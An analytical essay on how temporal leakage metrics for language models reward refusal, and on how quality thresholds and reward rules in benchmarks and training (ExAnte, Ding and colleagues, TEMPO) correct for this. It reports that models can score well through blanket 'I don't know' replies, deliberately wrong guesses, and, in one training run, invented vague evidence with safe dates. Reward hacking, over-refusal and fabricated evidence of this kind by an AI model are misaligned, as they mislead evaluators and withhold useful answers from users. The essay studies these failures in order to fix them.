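# Why leakage metrics reward refusal, and how quality checks on answers correct them

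## What a leakage rate measures and why refusing lowers it

A leakage rate is the share of a language model's answers, or of the separate claims within them, that leak, meaning that they use information the task forbids. That information may be a private person's details, a text that a developer has tried to make the model forget, or everything that happened after a given date, called the cutoff. The cutoff matters most to people who test forecasting or trading methods on past events, because a model that has already learned how an election or a share price turned out can appear to forecast well.

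A leakage rate is a constraint metric, meaning it counts only violations of a rule. A model that declines every question never violates this kind of rule, so it scores perfectly.

### Four replies with the same score

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens by asking how you would describe Twitter if today were 1 May 2015. An answer from that date could mention the 140-character limit and Dick Costolo, who then led the company, but not Elon Musk's 2022 purchase or the new name, X, which came after the cutoff. The replies below are invented to show how a leakage metric classifies them.

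| Reply | What it is | Forbidden facts in it | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twitter is a social network for messages of up to 140 characters. Dick Costolo runs it." | Good answer from permitted facts | 0 | No |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | 0 | No |
| "Twitter is a topic on which there is a great deal to say." | Vacuous answer | 0 | No |
| "Twitter is a photo-sharing service that belongs to Google." | Wrong guess | 0 | No |
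| "Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X." | Leak | 2 | Yes |

Only the reply about Musk counts as a leak. Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer, and a vacuous answer is text that breaks no rule because it says nothing useful. Both score as well as the good answer, and so does the wrong guess, because of how Ding and colleagues grade claims. They look for each claim among the facts available before the cutoff and among those that came later. If it appears in neither, they mark it as inaccurate but not as a leak.

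### Permitted facts, forbidden facts and the count

The definitions behind such scores come largely from Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, a benchmark for reasoning under a cutoff. For a question x and a cutoff t_c they define:

- R_pre, the permitted facts: everything about x that people could verify before the cutoff.
- R_post, the forbidden facts: everything about x that became verifiable only afterwards.
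- ŷ, the model's response.
- y*, the reference answer: the ideal response, which contains permitted facts only.

Ideally, the model would respond exactly like an oracle that had access only to R_pre. Nobody can observe that directly, so the benchmark measures only whether a forbidden fact appears in the response.

For a question with a single answer, leakage is binary: L(x) = 1 if ŷ is in R_post, and 0 otherwise. One of the benchmark's tasks applies this rule to the dates of disasters, elections and other events that nobody could have predicted. In one example, the model is placed on 11 January 2012 and asked for the date on which the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, which was two days later. GPT-4o answered 2012-01-13, which is a leak. An answer of 2012-02-20 would have scored 0, as would "I don't know". Liu and colleagues write that abstaining is the only valid behaviour on this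 task and that any other response leaks, but the rule they apply counts only the correct date as a leak.

Liu and colleagues use a looser rule for their stock-price task. The model predicts a share price one year ahead, and the prediction counts as a leak if it falls within 3% of the real price. A model can therefore avoid being counted as leaking by giving a wildly wrong number, while an honest forecast that happens to be close is counted as a leak. They acknowledge this ambiguity and expect it to be rare.

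Longer responses need a different count. Here the scorer splits the text into atomic claims, each a single self-contained statement of fact, and computes

L(x) = (number of claims in R_post) / n,

where n is the number of claims. If a model lists five facts about a company and one of them postdates the cutoff, L(x) is 0.2. To sum up a whole dataset, Liu and colleagues then report the share of questions with any leakage at all, so that this one late fact in five makes the question count in full. The choice matters a good deal. On a task that requires lists of notable computer science papers, GPT-4o with a plain prompt leaked on 82.02% of the questions, while the average share of leaked titles per question was 41.84%. Both figures are leakage rates, and a reader needs to know which one a table contains.

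A leakage rate can also weight claims by how much they influenced the forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, study forecasts that come with a written rationale. They rerun the model with different subsets of the rationale's claims visible to estimate how far each claim moved the forecast, then compute the share of the total influence that came from leaked claims. A late fact that decided the forecast therefore raises this rate much more than one mentioned in passing.

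All these versions work from what the model wrote, but a model can use a fact without writing it down. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast events inside their training data no better than events after it, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. Yet when the models also had to reason step by step, more than 98% of their reasoning passed an audit for references to later information, so a count of forbidden statements would have found almost nothing. Harder questions in the later period could explain some of the remaining gap. But Li and colleagues point to questions from the end of 2024, on which a model whose training data covered the period made clearly better forecasts than one whose data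 stopped earlier. Even without refusals, then, a low leakage rate is weaker evidence than it appears that a model didn't use later information.

### The memorization check

A model cannot leak a fact from memory if it never learned it, so a leakage score of zero on a question about that fact doesn't show whether the model respects the cutoff. For their single-answer tasks, Liu and colleagues therefore ask each question first without a cutoff, and include it in the leakage count only if the model gives the correct date or price.

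Models differ enough in what they remember that this memorization check can change how they compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled 88.45% of the share prices in the benchmark, GPT-4o 78.88% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 52.99%. Llama models recalled almost none, so without the check they would have seemed very good at avoiding leakage on that task. Ding and colleagues leave small models out of their experiments for the same reason.

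Zhang and colleagues measured the effect directly. They gave three models 1,942 forecasting questions whose outcomes the models could have learned in training, and 827 whose outcomes came after the training data of all three. They enforced the cutoff only by stating it in the prompt. The influence-weighted leakage rate ranged from 1.0% to 5.2% on the first set and from 0.2% to 0.6% on the second. They attribute even the leakage on the second set to invented claims that happened to carry late dates. The models had the same instruction for both sets, and their ignorance of the outcomes is enough to explain the near-zero rates.

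The check covers only memory. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a web search limited to pages from before the cutoff, the rate on the unknowable questions rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%, because material from after the cutoff got past the date filter. A model with a search tool can leak a fact it has never memorized, so its evaluation needs some control on what the search returns.

If a model refuses a question even without a cutoff, it fails the memorization check and the question isn't counted. A model gets a perfect score if it answers freely when there is no cutoff and refuses whenever there is one.

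### Answer rate times leakage among answers

For single answers, a short piece of probability shows how refusal enters the rate. Take the questions that passed the memorization check. Let A be the event that the model gives a substantive answer, and L the event that its reply leaks. An abstention states no facts, so L can occur only together with A. It follows that

P(L) = P(A and L) = P(A) × P(L given A),

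or in words:

**leakage rate = answer rate × leakage among answered questions.**

Statisticians have long used the same product for classifiers that may decline to classify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of cases that a classifier accepts, and measures risk only on those cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) multiplies the two to get the probability that the classifier accepts a case and gets it wrong. If the error counted is a leak, this probability is the leakage rate. However, the 2017 paper sets a limit on risk and prefers the classifier with the highest coverage within that limit, so declining everything ranks last among the classifiers that meet it. A leakage rate by itself includes no preference for higher coverage.

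Some invented numbers show the consequence. A model answers 95% of questions and leaks in 80% of its answers:

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

Its developer adds an instruction about the cutoff, and the rate drops to 0.08. One possibility is that the model now refuses nine questions in ten and leaks as freely as before in the rest:

0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.

Another is that it still answers 95% of questions and has learned to leave the forbidden facts out of nearly all its answers:

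0.95 × 0.084 ≈ 0.08.

The leakage rate falls from 0.76 to 0.08 in both cases, so you can't tell from the rate alone whether the model has become restrained, as the developer wanted, or has become nearly useless by refusing, without being any more careful.

The identity isolates the effect of refusal but does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. Wrong guesses count as answers, so they lower the leakage among answered questions just as real restraint does. Vacuous replies lower the overall rate too, by reducing the answer rate if they are scored as non-answers, or the leakage among answers if they are scored as answers.

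Published figures have the same ambiguity. On their version of the event-date task, Ding and colleagues found average leakage rates of 20.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 22.25% for GPT-5.4 and 42.00% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their prompts tell the model to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know the date. Gemini's rate may be about twice as high as the others because it recalls more of the dates under a cutoff, or because it replies "I don't know" less often. We can't tell which from the rates.

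Their results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, offer some evidence that abstention matters. Worked examples in the prompt cut its leakage on event dates from 76.75% to 21.75%, but raised it from 21.82% to 26.76% on a task that required a series of facts about a Wikipedia topic. Asking the model to check its own answer also cut leakage sharply on dates but not on Wikipedia facts. One would expect this pattern if much of the improvement on dates came from additional "I don't know" replies, which the Wikipedia task does not allow as readily. The evidence is weak, since the tasks differ in other ways too.

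After special training, the same model leaked on 0.75% of the date questions. A model that answered one question in a hundred and leaked in three quarters of those answers would have the same rate. Abstaining is the right reply to these questions, but the figure doesn't show whether the model would also decline to give a date that the cutoff allows.

### Why no dataset removes the problem

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question with a cutoff has a single-answer leakage rate of zero, the lowest possible. This holds for any set of questions and any cutoff, so more or better questions would not help. Someone who selects a model, a prompt or a training run by leakage rate alone therefore has no reason to reject this model. Liu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both recognize this problem and require a minimum quality in addition to zero leakage.

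This argument concerns what the metric permits, not how any actual model behaves. A model that used every permitted fact and no forbidden one would score zero, just like a model that always refuses. Training against the metric might produce either of these or something in between, and we would need evidence other than the leakage rate to know which.

### Refusals have no claims to count

The claim-level rate used for longer responses is undefined for a refusal, because a refusal contains no factual claims, so n is 0 and the rate is 0/0. *ExAnte* states no rule for this case. The formula in its 2025 preprint counts the questions for which L(x) is greater than zero, so a program that sets L(x) to 0 when a response has no claims will count every refusal as an answer without leakage.

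Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 20% of the claims in each answer leak. It then starts refusing 50 of the questions and leaks as before on the other 50. If the scorer counts each refusal as 0, the average leakage rate falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the model scores better only because it refused. If the scorer leaves refusals out, the average stays at 0.20, which accurately describes the remaining answers, but readers can't tell that the model refused half the questions unless the table also includes the answer rate.

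Some replies that are not refusals also leave nothing to count. On the task about computer science papers, Liu and colleagues exclude any title that a web search cannot confirm as real, so a list of only invented titles ends up as empty as a refusal. The influence-weighted rate is also undefined when none of the claims changed the forecast, because its denominator is then zero.

A scorer who excludes answers with no claims (0/0) will still miss vacuous ones. "Twitter is a topic on which there is a great deal to say" can count as one claim that isn't forbidden, which gives a valid leakage rate of 0/1, or zero.

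## The case for scoring violations alone

When the only correct answer to a question is the forbidden fact itself, no reply can be both correct and free of leakage. Rewarding correctness would then reward violations, so a scorer can only count violations. The event-date task in *ExAnte* works this way, and it is the best argument for using a leakage rate alone.

### How the event-date task works

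Liu and colleagues took about 300 events from Wikipedia's year-by-year lists for 2007 to 2022. They instructed GPT-4o to extract important events that were difficult to predict, along with their dates. Two human annotators then removed any that people could have predicted, because a model that works out a date from public information hasn't leaked anything.

Each question places the model one week, one month or one year before an event and asks for the event's exact date. The prompt tells the model not to guess and to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know. After the memorization check, between 79% and 87% of the events remained, depending on the model. The table shows the share of questions about those events on which each model leaked the date under a plain prompt.

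| Model | Cutoff 1 week before | 1 month before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |

An explicit instruction not to use later information cut GPT-4o's leakage rates to 38.0%, 9.5% and 3.5%, and cut Claude's by more. Gemini still leaked on 97.7%, 94.4% and 71.7% of the questions.

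### Why the date can't be the target

In their 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues left quality out of this task, writing only that the measure was "not applicable". In the version they presented in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, they explained that all the questions concern events after the cutoff, so the only valid behaviour is to abstain, and a correct answer is a leak. The leakage rates for the task are the same in both versions, so only the argument changed.

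Ding and colleagues, who reuse the task, also argue that rewarding the correct date would reward leakage, and that penalising uncertainty or abstention would punish appropriate behaviour. An invented scoring scheme shows both effects. It deducts one point for a leak, and may also add a reward r for the correct date or deduct a penalty a for abstaining.

| Reply | Leak penalty only | With reward r for the correct date | With penalty a for abstaining |
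|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | −1 | r − 1 | −1 |
| Wrong date | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | −a |

If the reward r is greater than 1, leaking is the model's best option. If r is smaller than 1, the reward only reduces the penalty for leaking, which the scorer could have done directly. The penalty for abstaining makes a wrong date the best reply, so training a model on that score would teach it to invent dates.

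Requiring a minimum quality doesn't help either if quality means giving the correct date. A reply would have to include the date to pass the quality check and omit it to avoid leaking. No reply can do both, so every model would score zero and the test couldn't distinguish careful models from careless ones.

### What the rate can establish without a quality score

The leakage rate on this task is most informative when it's high. A model can only leak by answering, so its answer rate is at least as high as its leakage rate:

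P(A) ≥ P(L).

Gemini 1.5 Pro leaked on 97.4% of the questions with a one-week cutoff, so refusals and wrong dates together account for at most 2.6%. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as a reply, but the model almost never gave it. The leakage rate is enough to show that the model failed to respect the cutoff, without a quality score.

The same inequality is nearly useless when the rate is low. When Liu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check its first answer for later information and revise it if necessary, its one-week rate fell from 60.3% to 2.7%. We can conclude only that the model gave a date at least 2.7% of the time. The other revised answers could be abstentions or different dates.

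Some comparisons also need only the leakage rate. Ding and colleagues found that models leak less on event dates when the prompt restricts them to information from before a date than when it asks them to assume that today is that date. They also leak less when the restriction comes before the question than when it comes after. Ding and colleagues infer that models have no stable grasp of a cutoff and respond to wording instead. The leakage rate alone supports the claim about wording, because the models' behaviour changed with the prompt while the cutoff stayed the same. This is true whether the better prompts produced more abstentions or more wrong dates.

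### When a scorer can leave out correctness

The argument relies on features of the event-date task that many other tasks lack. A scorer can do without a correctness target, meaning a right answer that earns the model a reward, if all of these conditions hold:

1. Nobody could infer the outcome from permitted facts. Otherwise a correct answer might be a good inference, and the leakage rate would punish it.
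2. Giving the correct answer and breaking the rule are the same act. Otherwise there is a good permitted answer, and the scorer can measure quality against it.
3. Abstaining is a valid reply. If the task requires an answer, a refusal is a failure and the score should reflect that.
4. The model passes the memorization check. Otherwise its restraint may be ignorance.
5. Readers take the result as a leakage rate and not as evidence of good reasoning, since a model can abstain without doing any reasoning.

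Liu and colleagues' share-price task doesn't meet them. An analyst couldn't know a share price a year ahead but could make a sensible forecast from what was public at the time, and Liu and colleagues compare the models' predictions with analysts' forecasts. Some of the task's prompts also require a number, so abstaining isn't a valid reply. The question about Twitter in 2015 more clearly fails to meet them, because the model could say plenty about the company without breaking the rule.

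Even the event-date task may not meet the first condition for every event. In their overview of the benchmark, Liu and colleagues list elections and sports outcomes among its unexpected events. An election's date is usually public well in advance, even if the winner is a surprise. For a scheduled election, the correct date is a permitted fact, so giving it is not a violation and "I don't know" is a poor answer. The two annotators may have removed all such cases, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many events the annotators removed or how often they agreed.

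Very short gaps between the cutoff and the event raise a related problem. Ding and colleagues set their cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event. With a one-day gap, a model that always guesses "tomorrow" gets every date right without remembering any of them. GPT-5.4 leaked on 49.60% of the one-day questions, 13.11% of the 14-day questions and 7.19% of the 30-day questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 shows nearly the same decline. Both research teams attribute higher leakage at short gaps to models' difficulty telling whether an event falls just before or just after a cutoff. They may well be right, but guessing dates close to the cutoff would also raise the one-day rate. Wrong answers could help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that guesses "tomorrow" on one-day questions should often guess it on the 14-day and 30-day questions too, where it would be wrong.

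In the EACL version, Liu and colleagues distinguish leakage from memorization and from ex-ante reasoning, which means answering only from permitted information, whether or not the answer turns out to be true. They state that the benchmark targets leakage, not forecasting or general reasoning ability. A low rate on the event-date task therefore supports a claim about leakage, but does not prove that a model can reason from an earlier point in time.

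### Wrong dates count the same as abstentions

Liu and colleagues' formula counts only the exact date as leakage. This is a better definition than their remark that every reply except abstention leaks, because a model that makes up a date hasn't used forbidden information. But making up a date still breaks the instructions, and the leakage rate doesn't count that failure.

If abstaining is the only valid behaviour, the reference answer y* could be "I don't know", and a scorer could give credit for that and mark every date as a failure. So the argument against a correctness target applies only to using the date as the target. Ding and colleagues would probably object that abstaining isn't the only acceptable reply, since they write that a question about a later event calls for either abstention or a prediction with a basis in the past. For most of these events, though, it's hard to see what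 that basis could be. Nobody in December 2011, for example, could have given a reasoned date for the wreck of the Costa Concordia.

A simpler remedy is to report the wrong dates and the abstentions separately. Every reply in the required format belongs to one of three groups, so the shares add up to one:

leaked dates + wrong dates + abstentions = 1.

Suppose two models each leak on 5% of the questions. One abstains on 90% and gives a wrong date on 5%, while the other abstains on 10% and gives a wrong date on 85%. They have the same leakage rate, but the second model invents a date for most of the questions it should decline. Someone who used it to test a trading strategy on past data would feed made-up events into the test. The scorer must already read each reply to see whether it contains the correct date, so publishing the shares of abstentions and wrong dates as well would take almost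 no extra work.

Another reason to examine the wrong dates is that some may come from memory. A model that dates the wreck of the Costa Concordia to 14 January 2012, one day late, has almost certainly drawn on memory, yet its reply doesn't count as a leak. The memorization check reduces this problem by keeping only dates that the model can recall exactly. It can't eliminate the problem, because Liu and colleagues ran the task at a setting that makes a model's replies vary between attempts, so a model that recalls a date correctly once may miss it by a day the next time. A table of how far the wrong dates fall from the true ones would show how often this happens.

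### Training a model to criticize answers

Ding and colleagues report the largest improvement on the event-date task. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to judge answers instead of producing them, a method they call Temporal Critique Fine-Tuning.

GPT-5.4 acted as the teacher for each training example. Given the event, its true date, the cutoff, the original prompt and a model's answer, it wrote a short critique that ended with a verdict of right or wrong. In one example, the cutoff is 10 June 2018 and the question is when rescuers brought twelve boys and their football coach out of a flooded cave in Thailand. The model answered 2018-07-10. According to the critique, nobody could have known the date by the cutoff, and the model should have replied "I don't know".

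The Qwen models then learned to reproduce these critiques. For a question x, a cutoff t_c, an answer y and the teacher's critique c, the training minimizes

−log p(c | x, t_c, y),

so that the teacher's critique becomes more probable given the question, the cutoff and the answer. The training never asks for an answer to the question itself. In the test, the model simply answers, without writing a critique first. Ding and colleagues expect practice in spotting leaks to carry over into the answers.

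Each question appears in twelve versions, which combine three cutoffs (1, 14 and 30 days before the event), two ways of expressing the cutoff, and two positions for it, before or after the question. The table gives the share of questions with a leak before and after training.

| Model | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before | 80.80% | 76.23% | 73.86% | 76.75% |
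| Qwen2.5-7B after | 1.60% | 0.00% | 0.65% | 0.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before | 81.44% | 65.66% | 62.28% | 69.80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after | 5.99% | 6.02% | 5.39% | 5.80% |

Ding and colleagues give no error bars. The smaller model's percentages are consistent with 307 leaks in 400 questions before training and 3 after, and the larger model's with 349 leaks in 500 questions before and 29 after. Many of these questions are versions of one another, so the number of independent events is probably much smaller. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain drops this large, so the method did reduce leakage on this task.

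What the models now do instead is less certain, but they most likely reply "I don't know" to nearly everything. GPT-5.4 was instructed to mark any specific future date as wrong, whereas the leakage formula counts only the correct one. The critique of the cave answer also names the reply that the model should have given. Training of this kind should discourage wrong future dates as well as leaks, which leaves "I don't know", the reply that the prompts invite, as the obvious choice.

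A model could learn to abstain here by comparing the event with the cutoff and declining because the event comes later. It could also learn a shortcut and reply "I don't know" whenever a prompt contains a cutoff and asks for a date. Ding and colleagues describe a task in which every cutoff comes before its event, so the shortcut never gives a wrong result. They gave GPT-5.4 a rule that only the correct date is right for events on or before the cutoff, but they report no results for such questions.

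The researchers' other experiments on event dates also don't show whether the model learned to compare dates or to refuse. When they trained the smaller model on one way of wording or placing the cutoff and tested it on another, leakage stayed between 1.00% and 4.48%. They take this as a sign that the model learned to check dates against a cutoff rather than memorized particular wording. But a model that refused every question would have scored zero on every wording. When they removed the verdicts from the training data, average leakage rose from 0.75% to 4.25%. This suggests that the verdicts help reduce leakage, but not whether they do so by teaching comparison or refusal.

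One result counts against the idea that the models simply learned a habit of refusing. Ding and colleagues also trained the same models to imitate answers that GPT-5.4 had written to respect the cutoff. Nearly all of those answers should have been "I don't know" on this task, so imitation should have taught the habit more directly than critiques did. Yet the smaller model still leaked on 35.50% of the questions and the larger one on 20.75%. I would not put much weight on this, though, because GPT-5.4 itself leaks on this task, and some of the answers it wrote may have contained dates.

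Ding and colleagues do not report three measurements that would help: how often the trained models abstained, how often they gave wrong dates, and whether they still passed the memorization check after training. Repeating the check would be easy, but it would miss a model that refuses only when the question includes a cutoff. Detecting such a model requires questions of the same form whose cutoff falls after the event, so that the model is allowed to give the date.

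One of Liu and colleagues' prompts sets the date at 28 January 2012 and explains that the model may date the wreck of the Costa Concordia, fifteen days earlier, but not the Port Said stadium riot, four days later. They used the pair only as a worked example and didn't score models on questions about events before the set date. Without such questions, Ding and colleagues' results do not rule out the possibility that models refuse to date any event.

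### Where the 41.89 points come from

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that their method reduces average leakage by 41.89 percentage points for the smaller model and 37.79 for the larger one. They don't explain the calculation, but each figure equals the simple average of the reductions in their results on two tasks, event dates and Wikipedia facts.

| Model | Fall on event dates | Fall on Wikipedia facts | Average of the two |
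|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.75 − 0.75 = 76.00 | 21.82 − 14.04 = 7.78 | 41.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.80 − 5.80 = 64.00 | 23.34 − 11.76 = 11.58 | 37.79 |

Event dates contribute 76.00 of the 83.78 points in the sum for the smaller model, or about 91%, and about 85% for the larger model. Most of the headline improvement therefore comes from the task that has no quality check. The rest comes from the Wikipedia task, where Ding and colleagues also measured accuracy and found that it rose. The average also mixes two units, since the event-date rate is a share of questions and the Wikipedia rate is a share of claims.

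If the smaller model had replied "I don't know" to every question about a date, its headline result would have improved slightly. Its leakage on dates would have fallen by the full 76.75 points and, with its results on Wikipedia facts unchanged, the average reduction would have been (76.75 + 7.78) / 2 ≈ 42.27 points instead of 41.89.

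## The case for requiring both no leakage and a minimum quality

Most tasks with a cutoff have a good answer that breaks no rule, as the question about Twitter in 2015 does. For such tasks a scorer can require an answer to be useful as well as clean, meaning free of leakage. Liu and colleagues count a response as valid only if it meets both conditions:

**Valid(x) = 1 if L(x) = 0 and Q(ŷ, y\*) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.**

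The quality function Q scores how well the response ŷ matches the reference answer y\*. The quality guardrail τ (tau) is the minimum acceptable score. A response has joint validity if it leaks no information and scores at least τ.

The definition of Q depends on the task. For Wikipedia facts, Q is the share of claims that the page supported before the cutoff. For share prices, it is the negative of the prediction's distance from a human analyst's forecast, so τ would be negative. For example, τ = −20 accepts any prediction within $20 of the analyst's. A refusal has no claims to support, so the scorer has to set its Q to zero or the guardrail won't reject it.

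The share-price results show why the minimum quality requirement matters. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o leaked on 86.56% of the questions, and its predictions missed the analysts' forecasts by $72.19 on average. An instruction not to use later information cut its leakage to 7.15%, but the average miss rose to $490.69. With the same instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a similar leakage rate, 5.91%, and an average miss of only $85.26. The two models look about equally good on leakage alone, but at least some of GPT-4o's leak-free predictions must have been far from the analysts' forecasts.

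### Why the rule applies to each answer

An average miss of $490.69 could mean that nearly every prediction was bad, or that a few were absurd and the rest sensible. Users need to know how many answers are both free of leakage and sensible, and that number can't be worked out from two averages. In this invented example, two models each receive 100 questions, and Q is the share of claims that permitted sources support.

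| Model | Answers | Leakage in each | Quality of each | Valid at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A | 20 (refusals) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 0.90 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Both models average 0.08 on leakage and 0.72 on quality. Yet model A never gives an answer that is both clean and useful, because every answer it gives either contains a leaked claim or is a refusal.

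Model A would do badly on the share of answers with any leakage, which Liu and colleagues use for whole datasets, because 80 of its 100 answers leak. But that share doesn't determine joint validity. If 60% of a model's answers are clean and 60% reach the quality threshold, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It would be near 20% if nearly all the leaky answers reached the threshold.

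Liu and colleagues report that accuracy tends to rise with leakage. Their averages only weakly support this, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the most on Wikipedia facts and was also the least accurate. Only a count of individual answers could settle whether the two rise together.

### How high to set the threshold

Liu and colleagues intend Q only to catch abstentions and empty text, not to measure forecasting or reasoning ability. The threshold should therefore be low, above the score of an empty answer but below that of an honest answer from someone with limited knowledge. A scorer could find the lower limit by scoring refusals and stock phrases with Q, and the upper limit by scoring answers from older models whose training data ended before the cutoff.

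A higher quality threshold starts to measure knowledge. Suppose model C is careful but knows little, while model D knows more but leaks more often. C gives 90 clean answers out of 100, of which 70 have a quality of 0.6 and 20 have a quality of 0.9. D gives 60 clean answers out of 100, of which 5 have a quality of 0.6 and 55 have a quality of 0.9.

| Threshold τ | Valid answers, model C | Valid answers, model D |
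|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 55 |

C leads by 30 answers at a threshold of 0.5, and D leads by 35 at 0.8. If the aim is only to exclude empty answers, 0.5 is enough and C is the better model. A threshold of 0.8 rewards D for its knowledge of the subject, which Q was not supposed to measure. Because the threshold can reverse a ranking, a scorer should fix it before seeing any results.

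Liu and colleagues call τ task-specific but give no value for it, and they list leakage and quality side by side without combining them. Ding and colleagues adopt the same rule, call the threshold γ, and also give it no value. In their main results, they also report leakage and accuracy separately, so neither team's results include a joint validity rate.

The share of answers that meet both requirements can't exceed the share without leakage. GPT-4o's published leakage rate on computer science papers is 82.02%, so at most 17.98% of its answers there could be valid, whatever the quality threshold.

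The limits are much wider when a paper gives only the share of leaked claims. After training, the smaller of Ding and colleagues' two models leaked in 14.04% of its claims about Wikipedia topics. If each answer contained five facts, the number requested in the original benchmark, then between 30% and 86% of the answers were clean. The share is 30% if each leaky answer had only one leaked fact, and 86% if all five facts in it leaked.

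### The same priority in training

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, apply this priority while training a model, so that good predictions count only once the model has stopped leaking. They trained two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on three tasks about past events:

- ranking five companies by their share returns over six months
- predicting the salary of an athlete who changes teams
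- estimating the probability that the petitioner wins a US court case

The model lists its evidence with a date for each item, writes a paragraph of reasoning that cites the items by number, and then makes a prediction. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, corrects implausible dates, such as annual results dated before the year ended. An item leaks if its corrected date falls after the cutoff.

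For each training question, the model writes a group of 12 answers. If any of them leaks, the quality of the predictions doesn't count for the whole group, and each answer receives

reward = exp(−0.5 × number of leaked items).

A clean answer scores 1, an answer with one leak scores 0.61, and an answer with two leaks scores 0.37. The reward depends on each prediction's distance from the real outcome only if all 12 answers are clean.

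If each answer in a group independently has a probability q of leaking, the probability that all 12 are clean is (1 − q)^12. This is about 7% when q is 20%, 54% when q is 5%, and 89% when q is 1%. Training therefore shifts automatically from removing leaks to improving predictions as q falls. On the salary task with the larger model, no group was fully clean at the start. The share of clean groups passed 50% at step 25 and reached 81.2% by the end of the 211 steps.

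The rule covers the whole group because the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This comparison makes sense only if every reward comes from the same rule.

### Why Zhang and Stadie reject a weighted sum

A simpler design would add the two goals together:

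reward = α × leakage reward + (1 − α) × performance.

Zhang and Stadie reject a weighted sum of leakage and performance scores because it lets a good prediction make up for a leak, when any leak spoils a test on past events. With α = 0.5, a clean answer with a performance of 0.4 gets 0.70, while an answer with one leak and a perfect prediction gets 0.80, so training would favour the answer with the leak.

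They also give a reason specific to GRPO. After GRPO standardizes the rewards, the goal whose reward varies more within a group of answers has more influence on what the model learns. When leaks are rare, nearly all the answers get the same leakage reward while their performance still varies, so the model learns little about leakage.

The first argument applies only when α is fairly small. Performance can't exceed 1 and the penalty for the first leak is 0.39, so no prediction is good enough to make up for a leak if α is above about 0.72.

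Zhang and Stadie's first version used a weighted sum, with a weight on leakage that began at 0.95 and fell to 0.80. Within 50 steps, the share of evidence that the model cited fell from 88% to 53%, as it learned to invent vague evidence with safe dates and to list few items. By step 200, over 90% of its answers no longer followed the required format. This reported failure had little to do with the penalty for leakage being too small. That version had no reward for citing evidence, so its failure doesn't show that a weighted sum with such a reward would fail too.

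The paper's proof that leaking never increases the reward under the group rule also has a gap. It assumes that clean groups get a higher average reward than groups with a leak. This may not hold, because a group of 11 clean answers and one with a single leak averages 0.97, while the trained models' predictions scored 0.63 to 0.80 on the test questions. The gap probably does little harm in practice, since GRPO compares answers within a group, where a clean answer always gets a higher reward than a leaky one.

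### Penalties for minimal answers

The easiest way to keep a list of evidence clean is to put almost nothing on it. When a group is clean, Zhang and Stadie therefore multiply each answer's performance by three factors:

- **Evidence cited:** the share of listed items that the reasoning cites, but never less than 0.20.
- **Number of items:** the number of items divided by 8, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Reasoning length:** the number of words divided by 120, up to a maximum of 1.

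Suppose two answers make the same prediction, with a performance of 0.7. One lists eight items, cites them all and reasons for 150 words, so it keeps the full 0.7. The other lists two items, cites both and reasons for 30 words, so it gets

0.7 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.04.

Before training, the models typically wrote 7 to 9 items and 150 to 170 words of reasoning. The targets are close to these figures, so they penalize answers that fall below the model's normal output. They give no extra reward for exceeding it.

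The penalties are much weaker while any answer in the group leaks. A clean answer can then earn up to 0.05 for citing its evidence and up to 0.02 for the number of items, and reasoning length doesn't count. Each extra item adds 0.0025, but a leak lowers the reward by at least 0.39. Listing an item therefore lowers the expected reward if the item has more than about a 0.5% chance of leaking, so this stage of training still favours short lists.

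Zhang and Stadie describe four successive designs in their appendix, but they don't report an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. The second design introduced the group rule and the factor for cited evidence, but training broke down on a different model, partly because penalties for format errors were badly scaled. The third fixed this, but Qwen3.5-35B began to list only 3 to 5 items and cut its reasoning to 60–80 words.

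The final design added the factors for the number of items and reasoning length, and the answers stopped shrinking. It also added a penalty for drifting from the original model, which could have stopped the shrinking too. The history is good evidence that models shorten their answers when nothing discourages it, but it doesn't show which change solved the problem.

None of the factors tests whether the evidence is true. In one example, the trained model predicted the next salary of the basketball player Patty Mills. It got a perfect citation score by citing all ten of its items of evidence, but one item gave his scoring average as 8.3 points a game, while Zhang and Stadie put it at 10.8.

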